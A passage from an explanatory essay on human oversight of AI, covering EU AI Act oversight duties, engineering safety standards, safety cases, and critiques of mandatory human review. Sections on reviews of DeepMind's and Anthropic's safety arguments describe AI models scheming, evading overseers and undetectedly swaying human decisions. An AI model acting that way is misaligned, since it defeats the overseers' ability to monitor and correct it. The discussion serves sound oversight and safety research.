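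Some of the old evidence will still hold. The dose limits will respond to any given order as they did before, although the new model may make fewer of the errors they can stop. The physicians' catch rate is the number most likely to have changed, as it did between models A and B. The hospital can measure this rate before switching by running the new model on old orders with known answers, collecting 100 of its mistakes and planting them among the drafts that physicians review. This test would probably reveal a fall from 90% to 70% before the new model drafts an order for a real patient, though it wouldn't prove that the new system is safe.

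## What do laws and standards ask of human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act will require hospitals and other users of high-risk AI to have competent people oversee it, but neither of its main articles on oversight requires anyone to measure how many errors those people catch. Engineering standards are more demanding and usually call for some evidence that a person will succeed before a designer can rely on that person.

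### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Others are products, such as medical devices, that the EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate, or safety components of those products.

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, divides the work of oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. It can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things:

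- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider has to enable these only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much to interpretation. The evidence for them also varies. A reviewer plainly needs the power to override an output, since they can't stop an error without it. Awareness of automation bias may help much less, since training in AI didn't fully protect physicians from a model's bad advice.

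A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on security cameras with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. That wording seems to rule out a double-check in which one person tells the other the answer. But Article 14 doesn't require that the second person not know the first one's verdict, and both will probably compare the same two photographs, so a stranger who closely resembles the suspect could fool them both. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the rule if they consider two checks disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

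The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the regulator.

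Article 26 leaves out several conditions that plant operators have to meet. It sets no minimum time for a review, doesn't require the reviewer's information to be independent of the model's, and doesn't require drills. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on an EU-hosted discussion forum, proposes a harder test: whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode the AI, what the clinician saw, what confidence score the screen displayed and which version of the model produced the recommendation. Such a record would show whether the clinician had a fair chance of catching an error, but not how often clinicians catch errors.

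### When the duties apply

The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Shortly before that, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. Lawmakers said that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

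The hospital's drafting model would probably count as a medical device, so the later date would apply. The duties may also shrink before then, because the Commission has to specify by August 2027 where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, in those areas.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore use an older model for years without these rules applying. The exemption would end sooner if a vendor's routine update counted as a significant change.

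### How engineers credit an operator or a driver

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail. For a function that is needed only occasionally, *safety integrity level* (SIL) 1 means that it fails between once in every 10 and once in every 100 times it is needed. Each higher level cuts that failure rate tenfold, so a SIL 4 function fails between once in every 10,000 and once in every 100,000 times.

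The standard allows a person to be part of a safety system, for example by reading a display and closing a valve, but it doesn't cover human factors in detail. Engineers have to find their evidence elsewhere, mainly in the process industry's conditions for human responses. SIL 1 begins at 1 failure in 10, which is also the limit the UK regulator sets for an ordinary operator.

IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, also describes how engineers can account for human action earlier, when they decide which SIL a safety function needs. They can choose a lower level if people could probably avoid the danger even when the function fails. This usually requires an alert to operators that the function has failed, a separate way to shut down the plant or escape, and more than an hour, or clearly enough time, to act.

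Carmakers can't give drivers an hour. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm, which it calls *controllability*. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. For a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation, controllability makes this difference:

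| Drivers or others who could avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|
| Almost everyone | None beyond ordinary quality management |
| At least 99% | B |
| 90% to 99% | C |
| Less than 90% | D |

The driver's skill therefore reduces the engineering that a part needs. To support the 90% rating, the standard's guidance suggests a test with 20 drivers. If all 20 avoid harm, the carmaker can be 95% confident that at least about 85% of drivers would. The definition requires 90%, and showing that with the same confidence would take 29 drivers. Showing 99% would take about 300, and according to the guidance, such a test may not be feasible.

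The ratings also assume that the driver is licensed, fit to drive and obeying the law. The Tempe crash showed that this assumption, though reasonable for someone steering a car, is a poor one for someone watching a car steer itself. A companion standard, ISO 21448, partly fills this gap by having engineers consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on automated steering.

Under both traditions, a typical reviewer of AI outputs would get little credit. The hospital's physician has no alarm and no drills. If the automotive scale were applied loosely to the mammogram experiment, even the very experienced radiologists would fall far below 90%, since they got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

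Standards for AI in safety functions are still developing. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function and describes safeguards such as a conventional program that keeps the AI's behaviour within safe limits, much like the monitor in the Simplex design. ISO/PAS 8800, from the same year, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for a reasoned argument that the AI is safe enough. Neither 2024 document gives a standard figure for how often a reviewer catches an AI's mistakes, so designers who want to rely on a reviewer have to justify it with their own evidence.

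### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and links each of those to evidence. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

The hospital's main claim might be that no more than 100 wrong orders a year leave the pharmacy. One smaller claim would be that pharmacists catch at least 45% of the errors physicians miss, and the evidence would be a test with planted errors. A reviewer would then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. For example, the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The hospital has to answer each defeater with more evidence or explain why it accepts the remaining risk.

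A safety case makes it hard to hide an assumption about people. "A pharmacist checks every order" can pass unnoticed in a procedure manual, but in a safety case it is visibly a claim without supporting evidence. The method's weakness is that the company making the argument usually wants to deploy the system, and may find its own evidence more convincing than an outsider would.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

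In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about whether its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could cause severe harm inside the company by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The company argued that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that it had performed poorly on tests of both.

DeepMind used human oversight to set its standard for stealth. It reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as skilled as those employees to sabotage it.

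For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in DeepMind's argument. They found that its description of oversight didn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can reject it, how quickly anyone can intervene or how to shut the model down. The safety case also gave no real evidence that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm by humans.

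The reviewers gave reasons to expect weaker oversight of an AI than of an employee. An AI works faster and can produce more than people can read. Many copies of the same model may make the same mistake at once. People who check an AI's work get tired and come to trust it, and companies save money by checking less. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. If AI also helps write the monitoring software, that software may not be independent of the system it monitors.

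Barrett and colleagues cite accidents in which one accepted change did enormous damage without stealth. A good counterexample is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other main example, Knight Capital, is weaker because the firm lost about $460 million, and their criteria for severe harm include a loss of more than $1 billion or at least 100 deaths.

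Barrett and colleagues' most useful recommendation is that DeepMind measure how well reviewers and monitors perform in realistic conditions, including when a model is trying to evade them, and provide evidence that the layers of oversight are independent. They did not show, or try to show, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They judged DeepMind's argument by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research.

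They also rated the system's severity, exposure and controllability, as a carmaker would. Severity was high by definition, and exposure could be high if Google used the model in products such as Search or Android. Controllability was uncertain because the model might get around its overseers. They concluded that the safety case needed very rigorous evidence. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker can ask for less rigour if it shows that drivers can control a hazard, but DeepMind hadn't shown that its staff could control the hazards from its model.

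### How much do Anthropic's safeguards contribute?

A system can also have a good safety record for reasons that have little to do with its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the risk that its models cause a catastrophe because they are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims the company didn't intend. It makes separate claims about the models' covert abilities, the likelihood that they are misaligned, and the safeguards, which include monitoring, isolated test environments and reviews of changes to code. Anthropic considered the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, undetected misalignment that affected all its behaviour.

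METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

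The reason a risk is low affects how long it will stay low. Suppose the hospital has had no serious injuries because its model drafts orders only for vitamins and mild painkillers. That record doesn't show that the pharmacists would catch a fatal dose once the model starts drafting orders for chemotherapy. Similarly, as Anthropic's models become more capable, its safety argument will have to depend more on the safeguards, which METR found less convincing.

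The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company's feedback didn't change their conclusions.

### Should the law require a person?

Supporters of mandatory oversight want people not only to catch errors reliably but also to be accountable for decisions, hear appeals, and use judgement in cases the designers didn't foresee. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* traces part of this thinking to the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, which present oversight as a way to deal with misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose.

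Appeals probably have the strongest case, because they avoid many of the problems that make routine review fail. The person complaining tells the reviewer which decision may be wrong, and often brings information the model didn't have. A rejected job applicant might explain that the software confused two employers with similar names. The reviewer still has to take the complaint seriously, unlike the technician who told the first Therac-25 victim that a burn was impossible.

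People can also respond to things that nobody designed a system to detect, as the Therac-25 operator did when she heard her patient moaning. This is a good reason to keep a person nearby, but it doesn't show that the person will notice subtle errors in hundreds of routine cases.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. One of his two objections is that people can't do the checking the policies expect of them. Experiments on automation bias support this for many tasks. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) support human oversight and propose a framework for making it effective, but they also accept that it can be beyond human ability in some settings and that overseers can add errors of their own.

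Green's second objection is that requiring oversight makes flawed tools look legitimate. Suppose a benefits agency buys software that is too inaccurate to use alone, so the agency has an official sign every decision. The official approves nearly everything. The agency has satisfied the law and reassured the public without having to show that it should be using the software at all.

The official may then take the blame. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel showed only that a valve had received a command to close, not whether it had closed.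 The valve was stuck open, and much of the early blame fell on the operators.

The Tempe crash followed a similar pattern. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the operator with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Some of the blame was fair, but Uber had removed several safeguards that might have made up for her inattention.

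### Replies to the critics

Green wants agencies to justify using the software in the first place; he isn't arguing for full automation. One objection to him is that removing the official from the benefits agency wouldn't make the software any more accurate and might leave people with nobody to complain to about its wrong decisions. That objection works only against someone who would remove the official and change nothing else.

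Oversight doesn't have to mean checking every output. Gaube and colleagues distinguish *real-time* oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from *systemic* oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. They add a third layer for enforcing laws and contracts. An official who sees one wrongly refused claim may not notice anything unusual, while an analyst looking at 10,000 claims might see that refusals doubled after an update. Systemic oversight makes effective oversight more feasible, but it comes too late for the first people affected.

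As for moral crumple zones, the AI Act puts its duties on companies and public bodies rather than on individual reviewers. Deployers who breach Article 26 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece for The Next Web, McClune (2026) complains that nobody explains how to comply with or enforce the oversight rules. The fines make that an overstatement, but regulators will struggle to prove that oversight was ineffective if nobody has to measure it.

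McClune also gives an example showing that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that a person does the checking. OpenAI uses contractors to grade its models' answers, and several reportedly lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

### Requiring evidence that oversight works

Green proposes requiring government agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that research supports the kind of oversight they plan to use. The public could then review an agency's reasons before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Gaube and colleagues would likewise judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Despite their dispute, supporters and critics of oversight could both accept a person in the loop who has been shown to make a difference.

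Before selling the hospital its model, the vendor could measure how many of the model's errors typical physicians catch at normal working speed. The hospital could then plant errors to check whether its own physicians do about as well. A small clinic would see too few errors to produce a useful figure, but several clinics using the same model could pool their results. These checks would take time and money.

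If the law demanded evidence only from companies that keep a person in the loop, some might remove the person to save money. A better rule would require evidence of how often the whole system causes harm, whether or not it includes a person. For appeals, a regulator could look at how long people wait for an answer and how often reviewers correct wrong decisions.
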